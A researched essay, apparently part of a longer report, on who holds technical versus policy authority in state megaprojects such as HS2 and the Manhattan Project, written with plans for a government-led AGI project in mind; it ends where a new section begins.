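# Who Builds and Who Decides: Technical and Policy Authority in State Technology Megaprojects, from the Manhattan Project to Plans for Government-Led AGI

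## The two kinds of authority and how to tell who holds them

A state technology megaproject is a programme in which a government pays for and directs the building of one very large technology. The best-known examples are the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. The builders need considerable freedom to choose a design, hire contractors and hold thousands of people to a schedule. The programme also needs a purpose, and in a democracy that choice belongs to people whom voters can remove. The question of how to divide these two jobs has returned because some in Washington want a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive work. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission,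 which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

Delivery authority is the recognised right to decide how to build a project: its design, contractors, staff, tests and schedule, within a budget. Policy authority is the recognised right to decide whether to build it, what the product must do, whether and how to use it, and when to stop. Builders are the scientists, engineers, officers or firms that hold delivery authority. Political overseers are the elected leaders, their appointees and the legislative committees who answer for the project's purpose.

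A hypothetical dam shows how easily the two rights can be confused. Suppose a legislature votes money to protect a town from floods and leaves the rest to a bureau of engineers. A 40-metre dam would hold back any flood smaller than the one that comes, on average, once in 50 years, and its reservoir would cover only pasture. A 60-metre dam would hold back any flood smaller than the once-in-500-years one, but its reservoir would drown two villages. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one flood too big for the lower dam is 1 − (1 − 1/50)^50, or about 64 per cent. For the higher dam it is 1 − (1 − 1/500)^50, or about 10 per cent. The engineers choose 60 metres. That choice depends partly on rock, concrete and spillways, and no legislator could have made it unaided. But the engineers have also decided, without being given the right to do so, that two villages should be drowned to make a town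 safer.

The legislature could take the decision back. It could require protection against a once-in-200-years flood (which has a 22 per cent chance of occurring over 50 years) and tell the bureau to find the lowest dam that provides it. The dam's height would still depend on flood estimates that only the bureau can make. The bureau's technical work could influence each of the other policy decisions in a similar way.

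| Decision | Authority | How the dam's engineers could end up making it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Policy | They alone estimate the floods that justify a dam |
| What it must do | Policy | They choose the height, and with it the protection |
| How to build it | Delivery | It is theirs by right |
| Whether and how to use it | Policy | They leave out the outlets that irrigation would need |
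| When to stop | Policy | They pour the foundations before the legislature reviews the cost |

Now suppose the minister insists on 40 metres, and the chief engineer briefs a newspaper and a friendly legislator until the minister gives way. The chief engineer has used influence, which is power over a decision without the right to make it. *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks 2020) describes a real case from President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. Senior officers appealed to allies in Congress and the press for a larger troop commitment, and many observers thought they were leaving the president little choice. Obama held the authority throughout, but the officers' influence reduced the options he could choose without too much political damage.

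Statutes and organisation charts record who has the right to decide, but they are poor evidence of who did decide. Disagreements are better evidence, because when builders and overseers wanted different things, the outcome shows whose choice stood. When they agreed, a signature proves very little, and it helps to know whether the person signing had a workable alternative.

### Choices that are technical and political at once

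Some choices fit neither kind of authority, however carefully the rules are written. HS2, a railway under construction between London and the West Midlands, offers recent examples. Britain's Department for Transport pays for the line and is accountable for its purpose, while a separate company, HS2 Ltd, builds it. The project has gone so badly that two official inquiries have examined who decided what.

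Politicians have the right to decide when a railway should open, but their deadline also determines how much design work the engineers can finish before construction starts. *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review* (Stewart, 2025) found that many key decisions on HS2 put schedule ahead of cost. Witnesses described pressure from politicians to keep up momentum and a fear that the government would cancel the line. HS2 Ltd awarded its main construction contracts before the design was mature, and overruns on those contracts became by far the largest source of extra cost.

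A performance target has the same double character. The railway's original purpose was to add capacity. The 2013 business case adopted the ambition to build the best and fastest line in the world, which raised the cost and, in Stewart's view, drew the project away from that purpose. In May 2026 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, told Parliament in *HS2 reset* that trains would run at no more than 320 kilometres an hour, which could save up to £2.5 billion and at least a year. Alexander had asked HS2 Ltd's chief executive to strip out complexity, and the chief executive recommended the change. Here the chief executive clearly had influence and the minister had authority, because she set the question and could have refused the recommendation.

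An acceptable level of risk is harder to classify, because it is expressed as a number and so looks like an engineering question. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactor designers to show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets this limit, but they can't calculate what the limit should be. A hundred reactors exactly at the limit would have one meltdown a century on average, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the electricity is worth and who lives downwind.

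Hastings-Woodhouse wants the same split in a government AGI project. A board would set the acceptable risk, and technical teams would have to persuade it that each model falls below that limit before work continued. The board would draw its legal power from Congress, but its members would be technical experts, so the builders would no longer make the decision, but it wouldn't fully pass to elected officials either. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, while longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. The President could also order a halt.

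### Why overseers want a separation

Voters can dismiss a president or a minister but not a chief engineer. Builders also have an interest in their own project, which may be money or reputation but is often belief in the project itself. Witnesses to the second HS2 inquiry, the UK government's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), recalled that the company's leaders had become "cheerleaders" for high-speed rail in general. The reviewer thought they had misunderstood their job. In the reviewer's view, ministers were responsible for transport policy, and the whole Cabinet was responsible for it on this scale. The company was supposed to build the railway within the scope and cost that Parliament and government had set, or report accurately that it could not.

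Woodrow Wilson took that view in *The Study of Administration*, an 1887 essay written long before his presidency. He held that politics "sets the tasks for administration" but should not interfere with the offices that carry them out. Officials were to exercise their own will in choosing means, and Wilson drew the line between "general plans and special means". He compared self-governing citizens to householders, who need not cook their own dinner but must give the cook discretion over the fires and ovens. Wilson also thought wide discretion helped accountability, because dividing power into small shares makes it harder to see who is responsible.

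The main objection is that special means can determine general plans, as the height of the dam did. Wilson partly conceded this, admitting that any line between administrative and other functions would wander "up hill and down dale". The essay's examples were tasks like collecting taxes and delivering the mail, where the method seldom changes the goal. But with a new technology, nobody knows at the start what the product will be able to do, so the general plan tends to take shape as the builders find out.

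The political scientist Samuel Huntington drew a similar line for soldiers in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called objective control, civilians decide when and why to use force, and officers plan and run the operations. The essay on the book at Classics of Strategy presents this as a bargain in which civilians leave the officer corps alone in military matters, and officers stay out of politics and obey whichever civilians hold legitimate power. An equivalent bargain for builders would let them design the technology freely if they stayed silent about how it was used.

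Critics reply that neither side can tell where military matters end. Eliot Cohen pointed to Lincoln and Churchill, who routinely intervened in operations and even tactics. They had reason to, because events on the battlefield change which goals are worth pursuing. Peter Feaver, another scholar of civil-military relations, added that the United States prevailed in the Cold War while its civilians habitually intruded on the military's ground, which one would not expect from Huntington's theory. Brooks sees a further problem with such a bargain, because an adviser who leaves politics out altogether may recommend something that no political leader can sustain. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded in Afghanistan in 2009, later explained the request for more troops as that of a "technician" with operational objectives to meet.

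### Why separation is hard

Principal-agent theory, which political scientists borrowed from economics, starts from the fact that builders know more than the people who direct them. A principal (the overseer) delegates work to an agent (the builder), who may want something different. Feaver applied the theory to the armed forces, and the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarizes Feaver's question as whether the agent is "working" or "shirking" and how closely the principal should look. The more resources monitoring takes, the less of it the principal will do.

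In the dam example, suppose an independent survey costs 2 million and would reliably expose an oversized design that wastes 50 million. The survey pays for itself if the chance of such a design exceeds 4 per cent. But the legislature has no good way to estimate that chance, and the engineers under suspicion are the people best placed to do so.

One objection to the theory is that its two assumptions, conflicting goals and unequal knowledge, do not always hold. The theory is built around disloyal agents, so it is less useful when principal and agent share a mistake. Neither assumption held well for HS2. Ministers and the company both wanted to keep the project moving, so on that point monitoring could expose little conflict. The company's own board also lacked a clear view. One member described the data in its papers as "a veil" over bad news, and the UK government's reviewer noted that ministers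 received the same information. Officials lacked the skills to fill the gaps. Senior civil servants earn about half as much as their private-sector equivalents, and the department relied on consultants, who do not take responsibility for the advice that ministers receive.

Creating two organisations does not solve this problem either. Lord Moylan, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords in June 2025 that splitting projects between a sponsor body and a delivery body had become the "settled orthodoxy" for the British government (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He argued that the department dominated the board of the HS2 company, which referred questions upwards that it should have answered itself. The 2026 reviewer found almost the reverse, a board with an "excessive and ultimately false sense of independence". The two accounts are compatible, because a board can defer to a department on awkward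 decisions and still regard the project as its own.

But knowledge does not confer the right to decide. Feaver (2024) says the main norm for democracies is that civilians have the right to be wrong, and acknowledges that this puts a strain on professionals. In return, professionals owe civilians candid advice early on. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) discusses James Golby's argument that whether officers should resign over a bad decision is a less important question than whether they gave honest expert advice before it.

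Don K. Price's *The Scientific Estate* (1965) deals most directly with scientists in government. Price placed public life on a "spectrum from truth to power", which Guston (2000) summarises in *Introduction: Making Space for Science Policy*. Scientists are at one end, pursuing knowledge under the norms of research, and politicians are at the other, pursuing power under the rules of democracy. The professions and the administrators fall between them. Professions such as engineering and medicine apply specialised knowledge under their own codes, while administrators apply general knowledge under close political oversight. Most builders of megaprojects belong in this middle ground, which is one reason a two-way division fits them badly. Price worried less about an overly powerful president or Congress than about an alliance at a lower level of government. The publisher's description on ValoreBooks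 refers to agencies and congressional committees that share an interest in a technological programme and gain power "without adequate responsibility".

The usual objection to Price is that neither end of his spectrum is pure. *States of Knowledge* (Jasanoff 2004) argues that people produce knowledge and social order together, so the ways they study the world and the ways they govern it each shape the other. The dam's flood estimate would be a small example, because someone chose which rivers to measure and for how long. This is a good reason to distrust the phrase "purely technical", but a government can still assign the right to decide and notice when somebody else has used it.

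### Five routes from building into policy

Builders who lack policy authority can still shape policy through a monopoly on expert advice, seats on policy bodies, direct access to legislators and the press, designs that rule out later choices, and sunk costs. HS2 shows traces of all five.

Under a monopoly of advice, other people can usually still speak, but they need their own data and analysts to compete with the builder. HS2 Ltd supplied most of the information that officials and ministers relied on. When ministers decided in early 2020 whether to go ahead, their officials' advice concentrated on that choice and left out other ways of building the same railway, such as delaying it for a redesign. Lord Berkeley, vice-chair of the panel then reviewing the project, dissented in a published report that doubted the costs and the company's competence. The panel dismissed his figures. They have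 since proved much closer to the present ones, though the 2026 reviewer still saw good reason to question the method behind them.

The panel's chairman, Douglas Oakervee, had once chaired HS2 Ltd, the company building the railway. His role is an example of a seat on a policy body. He led the inquiry into whether to continue building, and recommended the full route. Few people could have known the project better, which was a reason both for and against appointing him.

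Direct access is also a means of accountability. HS2 Ltd's chief executive answers to Parliament in person for the company's spending, and could in principle use that position to bypass the senior official who oversees the project. The 2026 reviewer considered this risk but kept the arrangement, reasoning that legislators should be able to question the person most responsible. The troop request of 2009 illustrates the risk of direct access, and Price's alliance of agency and committee is a permanent form of the same problem.

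Design decisions can rule out choices before overseers know they had them. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, observed in the debate on Parallel Parliament that the fastest railway in the world "has to go in very straight lines". A minister can lower the speed of the trains later, as Alexander did, but nobody can bend the track around a village once the cuttings and tunnels exist.

Past spending influences decisions about whether to stop a project. Economists advise ignoring money already spent and comparing only future costs and benefits. According to Alexander, even this comparison now favours finishing HS2, because cancelling it could cost almost as much as completing it and would bring none of the benefits. Continuing after heavy spending is therefore not necessarily a fallacy, and it matters who chose to spend early and on what. Construction started on the hardest stretch, from London to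 the West Midlands. That stretch alone offered poor value for money, so officials had assessed it on the assumption that a northern section would follow, but a later government cancelled that section.

### The choice of cases and its limits

The historical cases are the atomic bomb and the agencies that inherited it, naval reactors, reconnaissance satellites, Apollo, missile defence and the American vaccine programme of 2020, with France and India for contrast. This report uses them partly because people who want a state AI project often cite them. The *Lawfare* article argues that Apollo is a better template than the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 the White House said Apollo had inspired its Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to apply AI to science, according to World Nuclear News's *White House launches mission to harness AI*. Others favour the vaccine programme as a model,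 as in the *Washington Examiner*'s *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*.

The projects in this sample are famous, mostly American, and mostly successful as engineering. *The Science of Moonshots* (Mohsin 2026) notes that the same few projects come to everyone's mind, and contrasts them with the European Human Brain Project, which spent ten years and €1 billion without achieving its goal of simulating a brain. A list of successful projects can show that a way of dividing authority is compatible with success, but showing that it caused the success would require a matching set of failures.

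The cases are also distant in time, which makes them better evidence of how builders come to make policy than of how often they do. *Will the US government control the first AGI?* tries to derive a base rate from past government-led innovation, but warns that such a rate leaves out whatever is particular to AGI and to the current US government. It also notes that nothing today seems to match the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, at 0.3 per cent of GDP.

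## The Manhattan Project, 1941 to 1946: a policy circle that included the builders' chiefs

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and at its peak employed nearly one in every thousand Americans, most of whom did not know what they were making. These figures come from *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, an essay by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, for the Federation of American Scientists. Some plans for a government-led AGI project take the Manhattan Project as their model. The men who directed the work belonged to the small group that made policy, and in 1942 the government gave them written responsibility for planning how to use the bomb. Most of the scientists stayed in the laboratory while politicians and generals made the policy, and people often remember the whole project that way.

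### Roosevelt's small circle

On 9 October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, Vannevar Bush met President Roosevelt to discuss a British report on uranium bombs. Bush, an engineer, ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government's wartime science agency. Roosevelt told him to find out whether the country could build a bomb and at what cost, but not to start production without further authorization, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The President also restricted discussion of policy to six people. The physicist Cameron Reed lists them as Roosevelt, Bush, Bush's deputy James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall. They later became known as the Top Policy Group.

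Five months later, Bush told the President that the group was responsible for general policy and international relations, while the "technical aspects" were in the hands of physicists, chemists and engineers (Bush, 1942, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*). Bush and Conant were on both sides of this division between policy and delivery authority. They supervised the technical work and were also two of the five people with whom Roosevelt would discuss its purpose.

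At a meeting in December 1941, the group understood that Roosevelt himself would handle international relations and that Bush would act only as a technical liaison, according to the project's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), by the physicist Henry Smyth.

Congress had no part in any of this. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and the early money came from the President's discretionary funds. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions. Later, as Wellerstein describes in the FAS essay, they told a few politicians about the project so that they would approve the appropriations and keep their colleagues quiet.

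In March 1942 Bush himself suggested that the War Department take over the project once it was ready to build production plants. Roosevelt (1942), in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, agreed within two days, on condition that "you yourself are certain" of the department's secrecy. This left Bush, a science administrator, to judge whether the Army was fit to take over. In June, Wallace, Stimson and Marshall approved a plan from Bush and Conant for full-scale plants, and Roosevelt initialled it. The Army Corps of Engineers created its Manhattan District that summer. On 17 September Stimson put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the Army's work.

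### A written remit to plan the bomb's use

Six days later Stimson, Marshall, Bush and a few others set up the Military Policy Committee. Bush chaired it with Conant as his alternate, and General Wilhelm Styer and Admiral William Purnell represented the Army and Navy. Groves attended as executive officer and carried out the committee's decisions. According to Atomic Archive, Bush hoped the new structure would give scientists better access to decisions, while the Top Policy Group kept its authority over broad policy.

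Bush (1942) wrote in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* that the committee was in general charge of developing and manufacturing atomic bombs and "of the plans for their use as a weapon". Smyth's list of its duties runs from materials and research to "strategy, and tactics". The builders therefore did not need the indirect routes into policy that HS2's managers had, because their overseers invited them to take part.

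The committee answered directly to the Top Policy Group, so Bush and Conant sent their proposals to a body on which they also sat. Bush addressed the report of December 1942, for example, to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall, who initialled their approval. He asked for top priority for materials, another $315 million beyond the $85 million already available, and a government indemnity to protect contractors against the plants' unusual hazards. These included the "complete destruction of life" over a large area, which he thought very unlikely.

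The same report settled much of what the project had to produce. Scientists had recently raised their estimate of the explosive material needed for an efficient bomb from between 5 and 10 kilograms to about 25. Bush reasoned that the country needed one bomb "plus the ability to follow it up with others". The committee aimed at one a month, and the uranium plant it recommended would make a kilogram a day, slightly more than that rate required. A strategic judgment about how many bombs it would take to end a war thus determined the size of the factories. Stimson and the others approved the programme, but Bush had offered them no smaller one to compare it with.

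Bush was more cautious about foreign affairs. He promised to do nothing about post-war relations without "definite instructions", and he asked the President for them.

Below the committee, Groves had nearly complete delivery authority. He chose sites and firms, set production schedules and moved the project's headquarters to Washington. In a postwar interview, *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, he recalled no pressure from the White House or the War Department and said that Marshall did not interfere with subordinates. This is a builder's own recollection, but little in the written record contradicts it.

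### From deterring Germany to bombing Japan

Roosevelt first approved uranium research in October 1939 because he thought it too dangerous to let Hitler alone have such a weapon, according to *The Manhattan Project* by the Energy Department's historian, Gosling (2010). Wellerstein argues in the FAS essay that the American bomb began as a deterrent and that its purpose then drifted. Officials came to assume that the United States would use the bomb whether or not its enemy had one, and the intended enemy changed from Germany to Japan.

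The assumption that the bomb was meant to be used took hold very early. In December 1942 Bush wrote that if the enemy were wavering, a powerful bomb and its successors "might readily end the war". If deterrence was ever the settled purpose, the builders' committee had moved beyond it before the laboratory that designed the bomb opened.

*'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* (Malloy 2007), a history of how Americans chose their nuclear targets, describes a meeting on 5 May 1943 at which the Military Policy Committee agreed that the first bomb should fall on Japan rather than Germany. Its members believed the Germans were building a bomb and worried that they might learn from an American one. They thought the Japanese less likely to do so. The general view was that the best target would be the Japanese fleet in the harbour at Truk, a Pacific naval base. Styer suggested Tokyo, but others pointed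 out that the bomb should be used where, if it failed to explode, it would sink in water too deep for easy salvage. A committee of two science administrators and three officers therefore chose which country to attack, largely for a technical reason, and nobody at the meeting held elected or cabinet office.

Bush tried to discuss use against Japan with Roosevelt in June 1943 but could not engage him. The closest anyone with policy authority came to reviewing the change was in September 1944, when Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note at Hyde Park, the President's home, agreeing that the bomb "might, perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against the Japanese. Malloy takes this as a sign of inattention at the top more than of moral doubt. In the same year ALSOS, an American intelligence mission to Europe, ended the fear of a German bomb. That removed the original reason for the project,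 but there is no sign that Roosevelt or his advisers considered whether the remaining purpose justified going on.

Harry Truman became president in April 1945, and Stimson and Groves briefed him on the bomb on the 25th. They discussed relations with the Soviet Union and the post-war world, but not targets or alternatives to combat use. The people entitled to hold a proper review of whether to use the bomb never held one, though such a review might well have supported using it, since the war with Japan was still causing heavy casualties.

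### How the design pointed at cities

For two years after May 1943, officials in Washington hardly discussed targets, and engineers at Los Alamos, New Mexico, settled much of the question without them. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the bomb laboratory there. Its Ordnance Division, under the naval captain William Parsons, had to turn the physics into a weapon that an aircraft could deliver.

Malloy shows from the laboratory's papers that the division began with ships in mind. Oppenheimer and two colleagues calculated that the blast from an air burst would be nearly useless against a fleet. An underwater explosion might damage ships up to two miles away, though perhaps only up to 300 yards in a shallow harbour. By November 1943 Parsons's team was designing five weapons, including versions for air and for water, and was running tests in a pond. Oppenheimer thought five was too many, and in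 December he proposed postponing the underwater bomb, which was harder to design. Parsons resisted at first but gave way early in 1944. Apparently neither consulted senior officials in Washington.

An air-burst bomb does most of its damage by blast, which flattens houses and light factories but has much less effect on bunkers and warships. The aircraft had to drop it from about 30,000 feet to escape the explosion, and bombing from that height was inaccurate. With conventional bombs the air force could make up for inaccuracy by sending more aircraft, but the project would have too few atomic bombs to waste one. A city was easy to find and hit, and it was full of light buildings. In May 1944 Parsons told Groves that the bomb was meant to detonate at the height that would wreck the most structures, which he described as "dwellings and factories".

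Parsons and Oppenheimer were in much the same position as the engineers who chose the height of the hypothetical dam. Malloy finds no conspiracy. Groves received regular reports from the laboratory, and briefings during Conant's visits in summer 1944 made clear, at least indirectly, that the bomb was meant for cities. Two members of the Military Policy Committee's small circle therefore had the information. Stimson and Marshall either missed its significance or assumed they could return to the subject later.

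Many historians explain the choice more simply: the air force had already burned Tokyo and other cities, so using an atomic bomb on one crossed no new moral line. Malloy answers that deliberate American bombing of whole urban areas began only in late 1944, after the laboratory had settled on its design. The dates support his account of where the idea of bombing a city came from, but they are less useful for explaining why the overseers later accepted it. The fire raids probably made that easier. The design also left other targets possible. As late as 29 May 1945, Marshall told Stimson that the first bomb might be used on a "large naval installation", and that the Americans should then warn people to leave the manufacturing areas they intended to destroy.

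### The Target Committee and Kyoto

By then a committee under Groves had drawn up a list of cities. The Target Committee brought together Army Air Forces officers and project scientists, and it held its second meeting in Oppenheimer's office on 10 and 11 May 1945, just after Germany's surrender. The minutes list twelve people as present at the opening, eight scientists and four officers (Target Committee, 1945).

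They discussed technical questions, such as the height of detonation and what to do if an aircraft had to land with the bomb on board, but also non-technical ones. They ranked Kyoto first, partly because it was an intellectual centre whose people would be "better able to appreciate the significance of the weapon". They also had the diplomatic aim of making the first use spectacular enough for other countries to recognise the bomb's importance. They agreed that any small military target should lie within a much larger area that the blast could damage, in case the bomb missed.

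The members recognised a limit to their authority when they discussed bombing the Emperor's palace. They decided to make no recommendation because that should come from "authorities on military policy", though they had no such hesitation about a city of a million people.

On 28 May the committee settled on Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. It advised aiming at the city centre and ignoring the industrial areas, which were small and on the outskirts. Two days later Stimson called Groves to his office, and Marshall joined them. Groves reported afterwards that the two men "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto".

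Stimson's decision to keep Kyoto off the target list is the clearest case in the project of overseers overruling builders on policy. Groves kept pressing for the city, but Stimson took the matter to Truman, who supported him. Hiroshima and Niigata went back on the list. Nagasaki joined them only at the end of July, according to the Nuclear Museum. Stimson could veto a city, but other people had compiled the list he was choosing from.

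The veto may also have misled the President. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and misunderstood the one major decision he did make. According to Ross's (2026) summary of the argument, Stimson was so determined to save Kyoto that he exaggerated its contrast with Hiroshima, and Truman came away believing he had chosen a military target over a civilian one. On 9 August he told the public that Hiroshima was "a military base", and on this account he probably believed it. Malloy treats the statement as part of an official campaign to deny that the United States had aimed at civilians. Truman could have knowingly taken part in such a campaign, or officials could have run it while he himself was mistaken.

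### The Interim Committee and its four physicists

In early May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy. Its eight members were Stimson, his assistant George Harrison, James Byrnes as the President's representative, Ralph Bard of the Navy, William Clayton of the State Department, and three science administrators: Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Atomic Archive, the committee's charge included recommending how to use the bomb in wartime, but Malloy says that targets were outside its intended business and that the discussion on 31 May turned to them anyway.

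At lunch that day some members considered demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese instead of attacking a city. One of the physicists present remembered Oppenheimer and Groves replying that the only worthwhile demonstration would be on "a real target of built-up structures". In the afternoon Stimson said that they could not concentrate on a civilian area but should make a deep impression on as many inhabitants as possible. Conant, one of the builders, suggested wording that reconciled the two and let the overseers accept a city. The target would be a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Stimson agreed. Marshall, who had wanted a purely military target two days earlier, had left for another engagement.

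The Interim Committee also had a Scientific Panel of four leading figures in the project: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. The committee asked them about the first use of the bomb, and they replied on 16 June. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, reported that scientists disagreed, with opinions ranging from a purely technical demonstration to the military use most likely to bring surrender. The panel leaned towards military use, saying it could propose no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also wanted the United States to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and to invite their suggestions for cooperation.

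In the paper's last paragraph, the four wrote that scientific men had "no proprietary rights" over such questions and "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems of atomic power. This disclaimer was probably sincere, but it does not fit well with the advice before it. Physicists could estimate how a desert explosion would look, but their recommendation depended on whether seeing it would persuade Japan's leaders to surrender, which was a judgement about Japanese politics.

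Oppenheimer had also already taken a position on the matter. In September 1944 Parsons wrote to Groves that a staged test in the desert would be a "political and military fizzle", and Oppenheimer wrote to endorse Parsons's view that a controlled test should not be the culmination of the laboratory's work. Nine months later, Stimson's committee asked Oppenheimer for independent advice on much the same proposal.

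The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June. It recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. It was less receptive to consulting allies and, Atomic Archive reports, advised only that Truman mention a new kind of weapon when he met the other leaders in July.

### What happened to dissent

Lower-ranking scientists had been trying to reach the President since at least 1943. That summer Irving Lowen took the grievances of some of the Chicago laboratory's staff to the White House. In August the Military Policy Committee (1943), which the appeal was meant to bypass, discussed it "briefly" along with reports on plant construction.

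A year later Roosevelt asked Bush how Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, had come to know about the project. Frankfurter had urged the President to see Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, who wanted early disclosure and some form of international control. Bush (1944) wrote in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that he had assured Roosevelt that a group of "somewhat disgruntled" physicists was no longer approaching outsiders to press its own ideas. Roosevelt had listened to Bohr, but he was mainly worried about the security breach. Dissent was seriously difficult because the official channels ran through the builders, and a scientist who went outside them was a security problem.

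The best-known dissent came from the same Chicago laboratory. On 11 June 1945 seven of its scientists, including Leo Szilard, who had helped Einstein write to Roosevelt in 1939, and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, finished a report on the political consequences of the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed revealing the bomb through a demonstration over an uninhabited area, before representatives of other nations. Like the Scientific Panel, Franck and his colleagues said they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy, and then explained why they could not avoid the subject.

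James Franck took the report to Washington to give to Stimson. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that the Secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. According to the Nuclear Museum, Arthur Compton had attached a note criticizing the report for overlooking the lives the bomb might save and the warning its use would give the world. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. Compton was a senior figure in the Chicago work and one of the four panel members who advised against a demonstration a few days later. The report's central idea reached the Interim Committee, but as one end of a range of opinion summarized by people who disagreed with it.

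Shortly before the report, Szilard had also taken a memorandum to Byrnes, who was soon to be secretary of state, without success. In July he organised a petition, signed by him and 69 Chicago colleagues, that asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender on terms that the United States had published in detail. Szilard sent it through official channels, and it passed from Compton to the Army and then to Groves, who kept it until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. By then the order to use the bomb was a week old and Truman was still in Germany. There is no evidence that he ever saw the petition.

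The belief that scientists were kept out of policy is true of these 70 people and the thousands of others who knew even less about the project, but not of Bush and Conant, who sat on the Top Policy Group, the Military Policy Committee and the Interim Committee. Groves, the chief builder though not a scientist, attended nearly every meeting. Oppenheimer had no seat on the highest bodies, but he helped shape the weapon, the target list and the advice on using the bomb.

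Members of the policy circle were not always heard, however. When Roosevelt called Bush in to talk about Bohr, the President began discussing post-war cooperation with Britain, which he had already arranged with Churchill. Bush feared that leaving out the Soviet Union could cause an arms race, but he could not say so because Churchill's scientific adviser was in the room. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush complained that the President had negotiated without the Americans who had studied the subject, and had thought it "only part way through". In this case Roosevelt did exclude the builders, and he missed a warning that turned out to be correct.

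### The strike order and the order to stop

On 4 July, a British field marshal told the Combined Policy Committee (1945) that his government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. No equivalent document from Truman exists. Malloy (2023) points out that the closest thing to a presidential directive is a 25 July order to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the Army's strategic air forces. The acting chief of staff signed it, and Stimson and Marshall approved it.

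The *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* directed him to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. His forces would deliver more bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff", without further orders, so the pace of the attack depended on how quickly the project could produce them. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 80,000 people at once on 6 August, and the Nagasaki bomb killed about 35,000 three days later. According to Ross, Wellerstein thinks the second attack took Truman by surprise.

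On 10 August Groves wrote to Marshall that another bomb would be ready to drop after the 17th or 18th. Marshall replied on the memo that the Army was not to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. According to Wallace's diary, quoted in Wellerstein (2018), *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, Truman said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible" and that he did not like killing "all those kids".

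The builders did not resist the order. Groves had recommended holding back the next shipment to give the Japanese government time, according to the Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945*. The order is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if the builders had objected. It does show that Truman, who had held the authority since April, could take control with a single sentence.

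### Who made the five decisions

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Whether to build | Roosevelt, on advice from Bush |
| What it must do | The builders, with formal approval for the production target but little review of the design |
| How to build it | Groves and the Military Policy Committee |
| Whether and how to use it | Nobody formally decided whether; the builders planned how, and Stimson removed Kyoto |
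| When to stop | Nobody reviewed the project when the German threat ended; Truman stopped the bombing |

Roosevelt has the strongest claim to having made the decision to build. He limited Bush to research in October 1941 and approved full production the following year, though almost everything he knew about the project came from Bush, who was seeking his permission. The builders controlled the design and the production target just as firmly, and their control mattered more than anyone in Washington seems to have realised.

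Authority over the bomb's use is the hardest to judge. The overseers formally held it throughout, and they won the one open fight, over Kyoto. Marshall's preference for a naval target lost in a committee chaired by Stimson, who could have insisted on it. In September 1944 Bush and Conant proposed to Stimson a demonstration without combat use, as part of a plan for international control, but could not interest him, so it would be unfair to say that the builders' chiefs wanted to bomb cities and got their way. The builders made so much of the policy partly because their superiors left it to them. By the time Stimson and Marshall paid attention in May 1945, they had a nearly finished weapon, a list of cities and about two months.

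Congress was the last to become involved. The Interim Committee had prepared a bill for the peacetime control of atomic energy, but legislators rejected it almost at once because it gave the military too much control and allowed too little outside scrutiny. The law they passed instead in 1946 put a civilian commission in charge, and within a few years the commission's scientific advisers were arguing over the hydrogen bomb.

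## Atomic agencies and nuclear weapons policy, 1946 to 1978: when builders shaped the decision

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced the wartime committees, on which builders and overseers had sat together, with separate bodies. A civilian agency would make the bombs, the President would decide how many, and a committee of Congress would oversee both. Over the next three decades, builders still shaped several major decisions about nuclear weapons, sometimes because an overseer asked for their opinion on policy, and sometimes because they found an ally in Congress or gained access to the President's office.

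### What each body could decide

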